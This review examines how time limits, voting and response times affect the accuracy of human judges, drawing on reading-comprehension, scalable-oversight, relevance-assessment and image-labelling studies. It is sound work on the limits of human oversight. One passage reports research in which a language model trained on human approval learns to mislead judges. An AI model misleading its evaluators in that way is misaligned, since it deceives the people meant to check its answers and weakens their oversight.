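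The arguments probably didn't help because the wrong ones were about as persuasive as the right ones. Each writer also worked alone, so no argument pointed out flaws in the other. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after being misled. Judges who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Ten extra words in an option's argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, although right and wrong arguments didn't differ significantly in length.

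In the text-only column, accuracy was lowest where only careful readers had found the wrong option tempting. This puzzled Parrish and colleagues, because wrong answers that had fooled hurried judges should have been the most likely to fool other hurried judges. They had no compelling explanation. Chance may be part of it, since an option that three of five people happened to pick is often less attractive than that result suggests, and new judges would fall for it less often.

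#### The 60, 90 and 120-second pilot

The same study contains the only direct test of different limits on these texts. Parrish and colleagues varied the time given to a separate group of 55 judges, who rated the writers' arguments while the writers were still working. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several judges who saw arguments said they couldn't finish reading them, so half the questions in the second round came with 90 seconds. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the limit made virtually no difference to accuracy, which was generally slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

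The pilot is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the only limits compared within a round were 60 against 90 seconds and 90 against 120. Between rounds, the judges gained practice and the writers learned which arguments worked, so differences between rounds may not come from the time limit. Any gain from longer limits appeared mostly in the text-only condition, which requires the most searching and is closest to the QuALITY test. In the main experiment, half of the text-only judges had answered within 69 seconds, so a longer limit would have changed nothing for many of them because they never reached the existing one.

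### Five minutes

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes for each four-option question, mainly to find out how much an AI assistant could help them. Without the assistant, four judges averaged 48.6% (k = 0.31), about the same as Pang and colleagues' judges scored in 45 seconds. The five-minute judges underestimated their accuracy. Their average confidence was 38%, on a scale where 25% meant a pure guess.

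Two other studies used the same texts with longer limits and two options. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges five minutes and also supplied excerpts. The judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% and declined to answer 8.0%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave judges three minutes, but they also read an AI model's chosen answer and its argument. These judges were wrong on 41% to 43% of the questions even before the researchers trained the model on human approval.

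The next table puts the scores on one scale. For the judges who could decline to answer, it counts half of the refusals as right, as if those judges had guessed.

| Time limit | Study | Options | What the judge saw | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Pang and colleagues | 4 | Text | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, one round of arguments | 2 | Text | 68.0% | 0.36 |
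| 90 seconds | The same study | 2 | Text and excerpts | 73.3% | 0.47 |
| 3 minutes | Wen and colleagues | 2 | Text, AI answer and argument | 57% to 59% | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| 5 minutes | Bowman and colleagues | 4 | Text | 48.6% | 0.31 |
| 5 minutes | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds of arguments | 2 | Text and excerpts | 79% | 0.58 |
| None | Pang and colleagues | 4 | Text | 91.2% | 0.88 |

Judges who had only the text scored about the same at time limits from 45 seconds to five minutes. Judges who had three minutes and a model's argument scored worst, and would probably have done better without the argument. Judges who had excerpts scored higher with five minutes than with 90 seconds, but the five-minute judges were the better half of a group that the researchers had already tested, so the extra time may not be why they scored higher.

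The untimed judges spent 50 to 60 minutes on each story and its twenty questions, or about three minutes per question, which is less than the five minutes that Bowman and colleagues allowed. The untimed judges did so much better because they read each story once and used that reading to answer all twenty questions. Someone who needs many judgments about one long document should give all of them to the same few people, who will then have time to read it.

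### Is the flat stretch real?

A natural explanation for the table is that judges with 45 seconds and judges with five minutes only have time to search the text, so both correctly answer the questions that a search can answer. Accuracy rises only when there is time to read the whole story. *So much to read, so little time*, a review of research on reading, puts normal speed at around 250 words a minute and finds it unlikely that people can double or triple that without understanding less. At normal speed, a judge reads about 170 words (4% of an average 4,000-word story) in the 40 seconds that QuALITY allows with the text, 375 words (9%) in 90 seconds and 1,250 words (31%) in five minutes.

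But reading 31% of the text should help. Suppose that each question depends on one passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the story, and that a judge who reads that passage answers correctly as often as an untimed judge does. A judge who reads from the start for five minutes instead of searching would then reach k = 0.88 × 0.31 = 0.27, almost as good as the 45-second search. On these assumptions, accuracy would stay flat until reading overtakes searching at about five and a half minutes, then rise steadily, with no sudden jump, until the judge finished the story at about 16 minutes. After ten minutes k would be 0.55, which is 66% on four-option questions. Questions that need a third of the text or more would make the gain smaller early on and larger near the end.

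A sensible judge would search for 45 seconds and read for the remaining four and a quarter minutes. If success at searching is independent of success at reading, this would give a k of about 0.47, or 60% correct. The four judges in Bowman and colleagues' experiment scored only 48.6%.

One reason for the flat stretch may be that Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five people they hired. This person scored 89% without help, and they needed judges who couldn't do the task alone. They couldn't rule out cheating but thought this person was an unusually gifted speed reader. Reading 4,000 words in five minutes takes 800 words a minute, more than three times the normal speed, and the review of reading research suggests that near-perfect understanding is unlikely at that speed. Some of the texts are much shorter, though, and a good searcher doesn't need to read every word. With so few judges,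 including the fifth is enough to raise the average to about 57%, with k at 0.42, and remove most of the flat stretch.

The four remaining judges each answered the same 100 questions. If their answers were all independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If the judges tended to get the same questions wrong, it would be closer to ten. The average accuracy for people like them could therefore plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 60%, and if it were 60%, extra time would have raised accuracy by twelve points.

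Pay may have helped the hurried judges, and preparation doesn't clearly favour either group. QuALITY's hurried judges earned 20 cents for each right answer. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute judges earned at least $20 an hour whether they were right or wrong, although the researchers thought they all made a serious effort. The five-minute judges had already answered 100 questions with the assistant, seeing the correct answer after each one, and they probably knew many of the stories. Both sets of 100 questions came from a pool covering only 115 texts, so if the researchers drew them at random, a story in the second set had a 58% chance of having come up in the first. But QuALITY's 45 judges gave about 38,000 hurried answers on 381 texts, or roughly 850 each on average, so they must have seen many stories more than once too.

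The judges had four options at 45 seconds and two at 90, so the scores must be converted before they can be compared. With no extra time, a judge who scores 48.2% on four options should score about 65% on two under the know-or-guess model, and about 71% under signal detection theory. The text-only judges at 90 seconds scored 68% on the largest group of questions, which is between the two predictions. But their questions were harder than either conversion assumes, because the one wrong option was the most tempting of the original three. Doubling the time may therefore have helped a little, but this comparison is too imprecise to show it.

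Together, these problems make it doubtful that accuracy stays flat between 45 seconds and five minutes. Practised judges with 45 seconds in the last QuALITY round beat the four judges with five minutes by ten points, so differences between groups of judges are large enough to hide a real benefit from extra time. But the gap between the untimed judges and everyone else is much too large for pay, practice or the choice of options to explain.

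### Shorter and longer texts

No published experiment seems to have given the same judges the same long texts under limits from 45 seconds up to the 15 minutes or so that reading takes. The best substitute is *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, in which 39 people read shorter texts for 30, 60 or 90 seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 59% at 30 seconds and 83% at 90. The average over all three limits was 71.6%, which puts the 60-second score at about 73%, so the second half-minute added about 14 points and the third about 10.

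These people also read differently when they had more time. With 30 seconds they read at 191 words a minute, covering about 95 words, skipped 39% of the words and seldom looked back. With 90 seconds they slowed to 166 words a minute, covering about 250 words, skipped 31% and went back over earlier words almost twice as often. When a text is short enough, an extra minute lets the reader take in a good part of it, and accuracy climbs steadily, but on a 4,000-word story an extra minute covers 6% of the text.

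Earlier reading experiments gave similar results. Masson (1982) found that as people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words faster, their memory for main ideas, details and inferences worsened by roughly the same amount. In *Text Skimming* (2009), Duggan and Payne used articles of about 3,000 words, closer to QuALITY's length, and gave readers only enough time to read half. Each person skimmed one whole article and was shown only half of another, which they read at normal speed. Skimming helped people remember more of the important ideas, but not more details or inferences. In a second experiment, skimming was no better than reading only the first or second half of every paragraph.

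That may partly explain the result at five minutes. Pang and colleagues encouraged their writers to ask about characters' motives, the causes of events and the lesson of a story, and many of those questions require the reader to combine information. If people mostly pick up main ideas when they skim, four more minutes of skimming would add little to their scores on such questions. The comparison is imperfect because QuALITY's judges knew the questions beforehand and Duggan and Payne's readers didn't.

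People can also answer questions about much longer texts without reading everything. *LongBench v2* (2024), a benchmark for AI models, includes results from human experts on texts roughly ten to 25 times the length of QuALITY's, far too long to finish. The experts could answer "I don't know" if a question took them more than 15 minutes. They got 87% right on questions about networks of linked facts, in a median of 6.2 minutes, and 40% right on questions about financial reports, in a median of 7.0 minutes. There were only 15 questions of each kind, but the difference in accuracy is large given the similar times. Experts can find an answer in a network by following the links from one fact to the next, but they have much less to guide them in a financial report.

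## Quick relevance and image judgments, and combining several of them

Answers about a 4,000-word story are hard to judge quickly because the evidence could be anywhere in it. Many paid judging jobs are easier in this respect. Someone deciding whether a news article is about black bear attacks, or whether a photo contains a dog, has all the evidence on one screen and usually needs only a small part of it. Experimenters have cut the time for such judgments by half or more and lost little accuracy. The time saved can be used for second and third opinions, but these help only if judges tend to make different mistakes.

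### Is this article relevant?

A relevance judgment is a decision about whether a document bears on a search topic. Engineers need thousands of them to compare search engines, and lawyers need them to find the documents a court case requires. Rahbariasl and Smucker (2019), in *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing*, had 60 people judge full documents or short summaries with limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Both the 15-second limit and the summaries made judging significantly faster without significantly affecting its quality.

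*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) gives more detail on the same design with 48 people. Each person judged 20 *New York Times* articles on each of six topics, such as railway accidents, or radio waves and brain cancer. Half of the articles were relevant according to assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, whose judgments served as the gold labels. Each topic had a different combination of time limit and text length. The short version of an article was the paragraph a text classifier ranked as most relevant. When time ran out, the text disappeared and the judge had to decide.

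| Time limit | Full article: time used | Full article: accuracy | One paragraph: time used | One paragraph: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 69% | 8.7 seconds | 72% |
| 30 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 70% | 10.4 seconds | 71% |
| 60 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 72% | 12.7 seconds | 73% |

For full articles, judges took 56% less time under the shortest limit than under the longest, and their accuracy was three percentage points lower. That loss was not statistically significant, but with about 1,900 judgments at each limit, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of a few points. Even with 15 seconds for a full article, judges ran out of time on only 21% of articles, so the limit worked mostly by making them work faster.

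The extra time probably added so little because the subject of an article is often clear from its title or one paragraph. Accuracy varied much more by topic, from 66% for radio waves and brain cancer to 83% for railway accidents. Rahbariasl also cites an experiment by Smucker and Jethani that used different articles on mostly the same topics. Their crowd workers took 14.8 seconds per article and scored 79%, while people in a laboratory took 27.2 seconds and scored 81%.

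The paragraphs raised accuracy from 63% to 80% on the topic of police dogs but lowered it from 70% to 62% on radio waves. The classifier had also learned from NIST's judgments, an advantage it wouldn't have on a new topic. Still, in *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang (2019) reported that people with limited time found significantly more relevant documents using paragraphs than using full texts. Mohtadi et al. (2025), who study AI models as relevance judges, warn that a summary can distort the judgment.

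#### More false acceptances at 15 seconds

Accuracy stayed flat because two changes nearly cancelled out. Judges wrongly called 30% of the irrelevant articles relevant under the 15-second limit, against 23% under the 60-second limit, a difference far too large to be chance. They also recognised slightly more of the relevant articles when hurried, 68% against 64%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.29 to 1.12 with the shorter limit.

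In Rahbariasl's thesis, judges were reluctant to call articles relevant, and more so when they had more time. Half of the articles were relevant, but judges called about 44% relevant with 60 seconds and 49% with 15 seconds. Rahbariasl instead describes them as "liberal", meaning quick to call an article relevant, and increasingly so with more time, because the thesis leaves the minus sign out of the formula for bias.

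Real collections contain far fewer relevant documents, so false acceptances matter more. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 articles are relevant and the judges keep the same error rates. Accuracy would be 76% with the longer limit and 70% with the shorter one. Hurried judges would find two more relevant articles but wrongly accept about 67 more irrelevant ones.

#### From 30 seconds down to three

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, argued that a time limit can even improve relevance judgments. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the same experiments in detail. The researchers first had crowd workers in the United States and India judge news articles without a time limit. The median judgment took 13 seconds, and the best ones mostly took between 5 and 25. The researchers measured quality with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges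 agree with the gold labels no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

In the second experiment the article disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. Majority votes of five American workers had kappas of 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 at these limits, and those of the Indian workers had 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35. Kappa began to fall below 7 seconds for the Americans and below 15 for the Indians. The low scores at 30 seconds are probably misleading, because everyone started with that limit and was still learning the task.

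A third experiment avoided that problem by giving each worker the same limit throughout, using the articles from the first experiment. With 15 seconds, the kappa was 0.49 for Americans and 0.50 for Indians, against 0.50 and 0.47 without a limit. Maddalena concludes that the limit improved quality, but part of the evidence seems to come from comparing majority votes made under a limit with single votes made without one. When majority votes are used for both, the scores on simple relevant-or-not labels are 0.38 and 0.35 with the limit and 0.34 and 0.36 without it. Workers did about as well with 15 seconds as with unlimited time, which is useful for anyone paying by the minute.

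### Images seen for a tenth of a second

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues had people judge images so quickly that mistakes were certain, then used software to correct the mistakes. Each worker watched 100 photos at ten a second and pressed the space bar when they saw a target, such as a dog. People took about 0.38 seconds to react, so three or four more photos had passed by the time they pressed the key. The software matched each keypress to the photos shown roughly 0.4 seconds earlier. One worker's keypresses weren't enough to identify the dog photo, but each of the five workers saw the photos in a different random order, and only photos of dogs consistently appeared just before the keypresses.

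The next table compares this method with the usual one, in which three people work at their own pace and the majority decides. Precision is the share of items labelled "dog" that are dogs, and recall is the share of all the dogs that get the label.

| Task | Usual time per judge | Usual precision and recall | Rapid time per judge | Rapid precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.5 seconds | 99%, 99% | 0.1 seconds | 99%, 94% |
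| Person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 seconds | 97%, 99% | 0.1 seconds | 98%, 83% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 seconds | 93%, 89% | 0.1 seconds | 90%, 74% |
| Positive tweet | 4.25 seconds | 93%, 97% | 0.25 seconds | 94%, 84% |
| Word with the same meaning | 6.2 seconds | 89%, 94% | 0.6 seconds | 88%, 86% |
| Topic of a 105-word article | 14.3 seconds | 96%, 94% | 2 seconds | 95%, 81% |

The rapid method took between a sixth and an eleventh of the total working time, even though most tasks used five judges instead of three (the articles used only two). Precision barely changed, and nearly all the loss came from missed items. People read about eight words in two seconds at normal speed, so those sorting articles must have been recognising topics more than reading.

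Missing some of the dogs doesn't matter much to someone with millions of unlabelled photos, who can just label more, but it matters a great deal to someone checking answers for errors. When people had to press the key for photos *without* a dog, recall fell to 31%, and it reached 90% only when the photos were slowed to two a second. Krishna and colleagues explain that a dog can catch the eye at once, but making sure there is no dog means scanning the whole picture. Approving an answer likewise means making sure it contains no error, so the savings in the table are a poor guide to how fast people can verify answers.

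Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, measured individual judges on a harder task, telling ten breeds of dog apart. They trained 30 people and showed each of them 250 photos for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, then covered the photo and let them answer in their own time. With two easily confused terriers counted as one breed, accuracy was 88% at 0.1 seconds, 98% at one second and 96% at 2.5 seconds. Accuracy therefore starts to fall somewhere between one second and a tenth of a second. The drop was largest when the dog was small in the frame, from 95% at one second to 69% at 0.1 seconds. The slightly lower accuracy at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance, or to boredom, since people couldn't answer early and four of the ten in that group complained about the wait.

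### Several quick votes or one slow judgment

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time, because voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. Giving one 70%-accurate judge three times as long would instead raise accuracy to 82% under the evidence-accumulation model, in which accuracy depends on the square root of time.

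| One quick judge | Majority of three | One judge, three times as long | Majority of five | One judge, five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| 60% | 65% | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| 70% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |

Three quick judges gather as much evidence in total as the slow one, but a vote ignores how strong each judge's evidence was. Two judges with weak evidence for one answer outvote a third with decisive evidence for the other. If the judges reported the strength of their evidence and the reports were added up, the three would also reach 82%. Confidence ratings would recover part of the lost accuracy.

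The model overrates the slow judge, though, because it assumes that people use all the time they get. Rahbariasl's judges stopped after 21 seconds on average when they had 60. Hiring a second person may be a more reliable way to get more judging than raising the first person's time limit.

Maddalena and colleagues compared the two options directly in their fourth experiment. They gave each article a total of 150 seconds of judging time and varied how many workers split it. Each worker had to look at the article for their full share of the time before answering.

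| Judges per article | Seconds each | Kappa, American workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 16.7 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Maddalena recommends 25 to 30 seconds per judgment, with five or six judges. The evidence for an exact optimum is weak, because the scores vary erratically between neighbouring rows. But neither 25 six-second judgments nor three long ones were ever the best choice. Articles on the two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet eye damage, got the worst judgments at almost any time limit.

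#### Finding faults takes a different rule

Majority voting works poorly when judges are searching for an error. In the search model's example, a judge has a 22% chance of finding the fault in 30 seconds, but at least two of three judges find it only 12.5% of the time. If one find is enough to reject the answer, the three catch the fault 53% of the time, the same as one judge with 90 seconds. Rejecting an answer on a single report works because judges who search for obvious faults seldom report one that isn't there.

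The tie between three quick judges and one slow one depends on the judges searching the answer at random. If everyone instead reads from the top, and 30 seconds covers the first quarter of the answer, three quick judges will all check the same quarter, while one judge with 90 seconds will check three quarters. Giving each quick judge a different part to read would remove this disadvantage, at least for errors that a reader can spot without the rest of the answer.

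In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) used the one-find rule on videos of people doing things at home. Workers watched a 30-second video at double speed and ticked which of 52 kinds of activity they had seen. A single pass took 1.1 minutes per video and found 45% of the known activities. Asking each viewer about a single activity found 56%, but took 52 viewings and 8.6 minutes. In a later comparison, three quick passes found 76.7% in 3.8 minutes, while an improved version of the one-question method found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes.

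Sigurdsson and colleagues treated each pass like a glance in the search model, so that n passes which each find a share r together find 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If people missed things independently, as this assumes, finding 76.7% after three passes would mean that each pass found about 38%, and five passes would find 91%. Five passes actually found 85.3%, evidently because some activities were easy for everyone to miss. Precision also fell, from 83.8% after three passes to 81.2% after five, because one mistaken tick was enough to add a false label.

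### When everyone makes the same mistake

The gain from voting therefore depends on whether judges make mistakes on the same items. When Krishna and colleagues had workers look for photos of people eating breakfast, some reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs, so pooling their keypresses found more breakfasts than any one person would. With ten workers instead of five, recall on the image task rose to 96%, matching the usual method in a fifth of the time. But 72% of the missed photos were atypical examples of their kind. An otterhound doesn't look much like most people's idea of a dog, so another five hurried workers could easily miss it too.

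The evidence-accumulation model can represent both cases. In the earlier example, a judge reaches 67% accuracy in 25 seconds and levels off at 84% because the quality of the evidence varies. That variation may come from the items, so that the same ones mislead everybody, or from the judges, so that each is misled by different answers.

| Total judging time | One judge | Votes of 25 seconds each, everyone misled by the same items | Votes of 25 seconds each, judges misled by different items |
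|---|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| 125 seconds | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 84% | 100% |

Voting beats the slow judge only in the last column, and its advantage grows with the number of voters. Other people can correct mistakes that a judge would still make with more time.

Large panels can do worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and only 40% of the time on the rest, which contain a tempting wrong answer. The average is 70%, as before, but three votes reach 72% instead of 78%. Five votes do no better, nine fall back to 71%, and a very large panel ends up at 60% because it misses every question with a tempting wrong answer.

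The hurried QuALITY readers were close to this situation. On each question in the hard half, most of the five readers were wrong, so the majority was right on only half of all the questions. That is hardly better than the 48.2% that one reader scored alone, although the five used 225 seconds between them.

When questions have four options, a panel's accuracy depends heavily on how the wrong votes are spread. Suppose three independent judges are each right 48.2% of the time and the option with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The panel is right 56% of the time if mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, but 47% if they all fall on the same one. Many QuALITY questions probably have one wrong option that draws most of the mistakes, because their writers were trying to fool hurried readers.

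An experimenter can accept only the labels on which quick judges agree and send the remaining items to someone with more time. Lim and colleagues tested the first step. For each photo, they drew three judges at random from those who had seen it for a tenth of a second, and kept the label if a two-thirds majority chose it. On average, 161 of the 250 photos passed, and 99.6% of their labels were right. The rule must in practice have required all three judges to agree, because accepting two matching votes out of three would have let through well over 200 photos. The remaining 89 photos would need a longer look. That number fell to 38 when judges saw each photo for one second.

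Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when some questions have tempting wrong answers. In the example that includes them, all three judges agree on 55% of the questions, and 16% of those shared verdicts are wrong. The slow judge doesn't catch these errors because that judge sees only the questions on which the others disagree.

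## Time imposed on judges and time they choose to spend

Labelling platforms record how long each judgment takes, so people who hire judges already have plenty of data on time and accuracy. But the accuracy of judgments that took less than 30 seconds doesn't reliably predict the effect of a 30-second limit, because judges spend longer on hard items and skilled judges often need less time than beginners.

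Suppose three judges work at their own pace, and more time would make each of them more accurate.

| Judge | Accuracy with 20 seconds | With 40 seconds | With 60 seconds | Time the judge chooses | Accuracy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% | 90% | 93% | 20 seconds | 85% |
| Regular | 70% | 77% | 82% | 40 seconds | 77% |
| Beginner | 55% | 63% | 70% | 60 seconds | 70% |

A 20-second limit would lower average accuracy from 77% to 70%, and the beginner would do little better than chance. Someone reading the log might expect 85% instead, because accuracy there falls by seven or eight points with every extra 20 seconds spent. Stafford et al. (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, warn against treating speed or accuracy alone as a measure of ability, because people also choose how to trade one for the other.

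Differences between items have the same effect on a single judge. In the diffusion model, a judge might have a stopping threshold that gives 84% accuracy in an average of 57 seconds on items with v/s = 0.1. With the same threshold, the judge averages 39 seconds and 97% accuracy on easier items (v/s = 0.2), and 65 seconds and 70% accuracy on harder ones (v/s = 0.05). The judge is less accurate on the items that take longer, but a 39-second limit would lower accuracy on the hard items further, to 62% at best.

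### Positive, negative and flat correlations

Studies of judges who chose their own time have found widely varying relations between time and accuracy. In the 90-second experiment with excerpts and arguments, Parrish and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's average time and average accuracy in any condition. Judges who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.43, so some were better at the task. If the better judges were also quicker, their skill could have hidden a benefit from extra time.

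Sigurdsson and colleagues found that slower workers labelled videos slightly better. Time correlated 0.227 with recall and 0.036 with precision, so it accounted for about 5% of the variance between workers in recall and 0.1% in precision. They decided to ignore the trend and improve the task instead. That makes sense for hiring, since choosing slower workers would improve the labels very little, but comparing different workers doesn't show how much more the same worker would find with more time.

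Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied crowd workers in the United States and India who had judged whether a web page matched a name in a news article. Overall, very fast and very slow judgments were the least accurate. The researchers then looked separately at 13 correct matches that each had at least ten judgments. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three and significantly less accurate on two, and the other eight showed no significant relation between time and accuracy. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 13, so some of the variation between items is probably real.

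Venanzi and colleagues attribute the variety to difficulty. A worker can match "Switzerland" to its page at a glance, and the best judgments of that item took between 5 and 20 seconds. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous, so a worker may have to open the page and read it. All 13 matches in the analysis were correct, so every mistake was a false rejection. The results therefore don't show whether slower workers accept fewer wrong matches. Recorded times also include breaks, because workers can accept a task and return to it later.

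The relationship between time and accuracy also varies across tests of reading and problem solving. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from 1,020 adults in Germany who had no overall time limit. On reading tasks, such as finding the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules, people who spent longer were less likely to be right, especially if the task was easy. On problem-solving tasks, such as searching several job sites for those that required neither a fee nor registration, people who spent longer were more likely to succeed, especially if the task was hard.

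Goldhammer and colleagues argue that reading is largely automatic for a practised reader, so slowness is a sign of trouble, whereas solving a problem takes deliberate steps that a person can't safely skip. Judging answers involves both automatic and deliberate work. On this account, taking a long time would be a bad sign when deciding whether a reply is polite but a good sign when checking a calculation. A log that mixed the two kinds of judgment could easily show no relation between time and accuracy. Neubauer found a similar pattern with figure puzzles in 1990. Time and score were uncorrelated overall, but they correlated negatively on easy puzzles and positively on hard ones.

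*Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examines 29 data sets from cognitive tasks. When a person took a little longer than usual, accuracy did not reliably rise, and response time was typically a weak predictor of whether an answer was right.

### When the experiment and the log disagree

De Boeck, Chen and Davison (2017), in *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses*, gave people a test with and without a time limit on each question. The limit lowered accuracy, but within each condition the faster answers were more accurate. The researchers think that people's mental capacity varies during a test, so that someone who is concentrating well answers both faster and better. For judges, this means that the fast judgments in a log may come from their most alert moments, while a time limit also speeds up the judgments they make when less alert.

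A US medical licensing exam shows the same conflict. Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* includes an experiment that randomly gave candidates between 28 and 44 questions to answer in an hour, or between 129 and 82 seconds per question. Scores on the questions that all versions shared rose modestly as the number of questions fell from 44 to 32 and then stopped rising, so more time helped up to about 112 seconds per question.

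The exam's logs appear to show the opposite. Accuracy is near chance for very short times, climbs quickly, peaks well before the average time that candidates spend on a question, and then slowly declines. The chapter on these results sums this up as "it takes more time to be wrong". The experiment showed that hurrying candidates lowers their scores, so the pattern in the logs does not mean that they should hurry.

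Logs can also overstate how much time people need. Candidates given 28 questions instead of 32 used the extra time but scored no better. More than half of the candidates spent at least five minutes of the hour checking their work after they had already reached their highest score. In a separate analysis of 44-question sections, candidates went back to 16 questions on average and changed 1.4 answers, which raised their average score very little. The average time that unhurried judges take may therefore be longer than the time limit they need.

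### Rapid guessing

Some very short times come from people who aren't trying. In Margolis and Feinberg's book, Wise and Kuhfeld analyze more than 200,000 answers to one four-option reading question in a school test without time pressure. Answers that took less than about 9.5 seconds were right 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Answers that took slightly longer were right 42% of the time. Strong students did much better than weak ones among the slower answers, but there was little difference among the fastest.

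Across 15 questions, students who guessed rapidly picked option B 30% to 40% of the time and option D 10% to 20% of the time, whether or not the option was correct. Their guesses were therefore right about a third of the time when the answer was B and about a seventh of the time when it was D. If a correction for guessing sets g, the chance of guessing correctly, at 0.25, that value is too low when the answer is B and too high when it is D, which is a good reason to shuffle the options.

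Students made more rapid guesses on questions that had more text or looked more tiring, and many switched between guessing and trying. Judges who assess long answers may well do the same. The OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills*, which also uses response times to identify people who aren't trying, reports that disengagement strongly reduces the chance of a correct answer.

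Guesses can reverse the correlation between time and accuracy. Suppose a log contains 100 guesses that take 2 seconds and are right 50% of the time, 500 easy judgments that take 10 seconds and are right 95% of the time, and 400 hard ones that take 40 seconds and are right 70% of the time. Accuracy rises with time and then falls, as in the licensing exam, even though no judge's accuracy on any one item follows that curve. If the experimenter deletes the guesses, accuracy only falls with time.

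A time limit can lower accuracy even without rapid guesses. In the 44-question version of the licensing exam, candidates averaged 71% over the first 32 positions, before guesses and blanks became common. Guesses and blanks alone should have lowered accuracy at the last position to 67%, but it fell to 64%. Candidates who were still trying must also have lost accuracy by hurrying, and that loss can be completely hidden when people pace themselves evenly through a whole session.

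Response times are still useful for deciding which judgments to trust. Venanzi and colleagues built a model that estimates the window of time in which conscientious workers finish each item, and gives less weight to votes from workers who often finish outside these windows. Its labels were up to 11% more accurate than those from other ways of combining votes. It doesn't matter whether haste caused the errors, because the model only has to detect careless work after the fact.

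### Response time as a sign of a strong preference

A developer who asks judges to choose between two answers usually records only the choice, which doesn't show how strongly the judge preferred it. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues also use how long the judge takes to choose, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations on three real data sets, their method learned preferences faster than a method that used choices alone.

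The method uses a simplified diffusion model, in which v now stands for the strength of the preference. D is the share of choices for the first answer minus the share for the second. For a judge who stops at a threshold b, D = tanh(vb/s²) and the mean time is D · b/v. Dividing D by the mean time gives v/b, the strength of the preference relative to the judge's threshold. Response times help most when preferences are strong. With the same threshold as before, judges would choose the better answer 99.3% of the time if v/s = 0.3 and practically always if v/s = 0.6. These two cases would be hard to distinguish from a hundred choices alone, but their mean times are 27 and 14 seconds.

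The calculation assumes a constant threshold, but the threshold may fall if a judge gets tired or a deadline is near. Halving the threshold doubles v/b, so a hurried judge with v/s = 0.3 would get the same score as an unhurried judge with v/s = 0.6, and the effect of time pressure would look like stronger conviction.

The recorded time must also reflect the decision and little else. Reading two 200-word replies takes about 96 seconds at normal speed, far more than the 13-second difference in the example, so the method needs a good estimate of reading time. Rapid guesses also distort the results, because a single two-second click looks like a very strong preference. Over many judgments of the same pair, random clicks cancel out and D approaches zero, but preference data sets often contain only one judgment of each pair.

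Even a perfect measure of preference strength wouldn't measure accuracy. A judge may quickly and firmly prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake.

### What only randomly assigned limits can show

Measuring how much accuracy judges would lose with 30 seconds instead of 60 requires an experiment that assigns the limits at random, so that each limit gets a similar mix of skilled and unskilled judges and of easy and hard items. Such an experiment is also needed to find out whether a limit hurts beginners more than experts, and whether an extra minute improves accuracy enough to justify the time.

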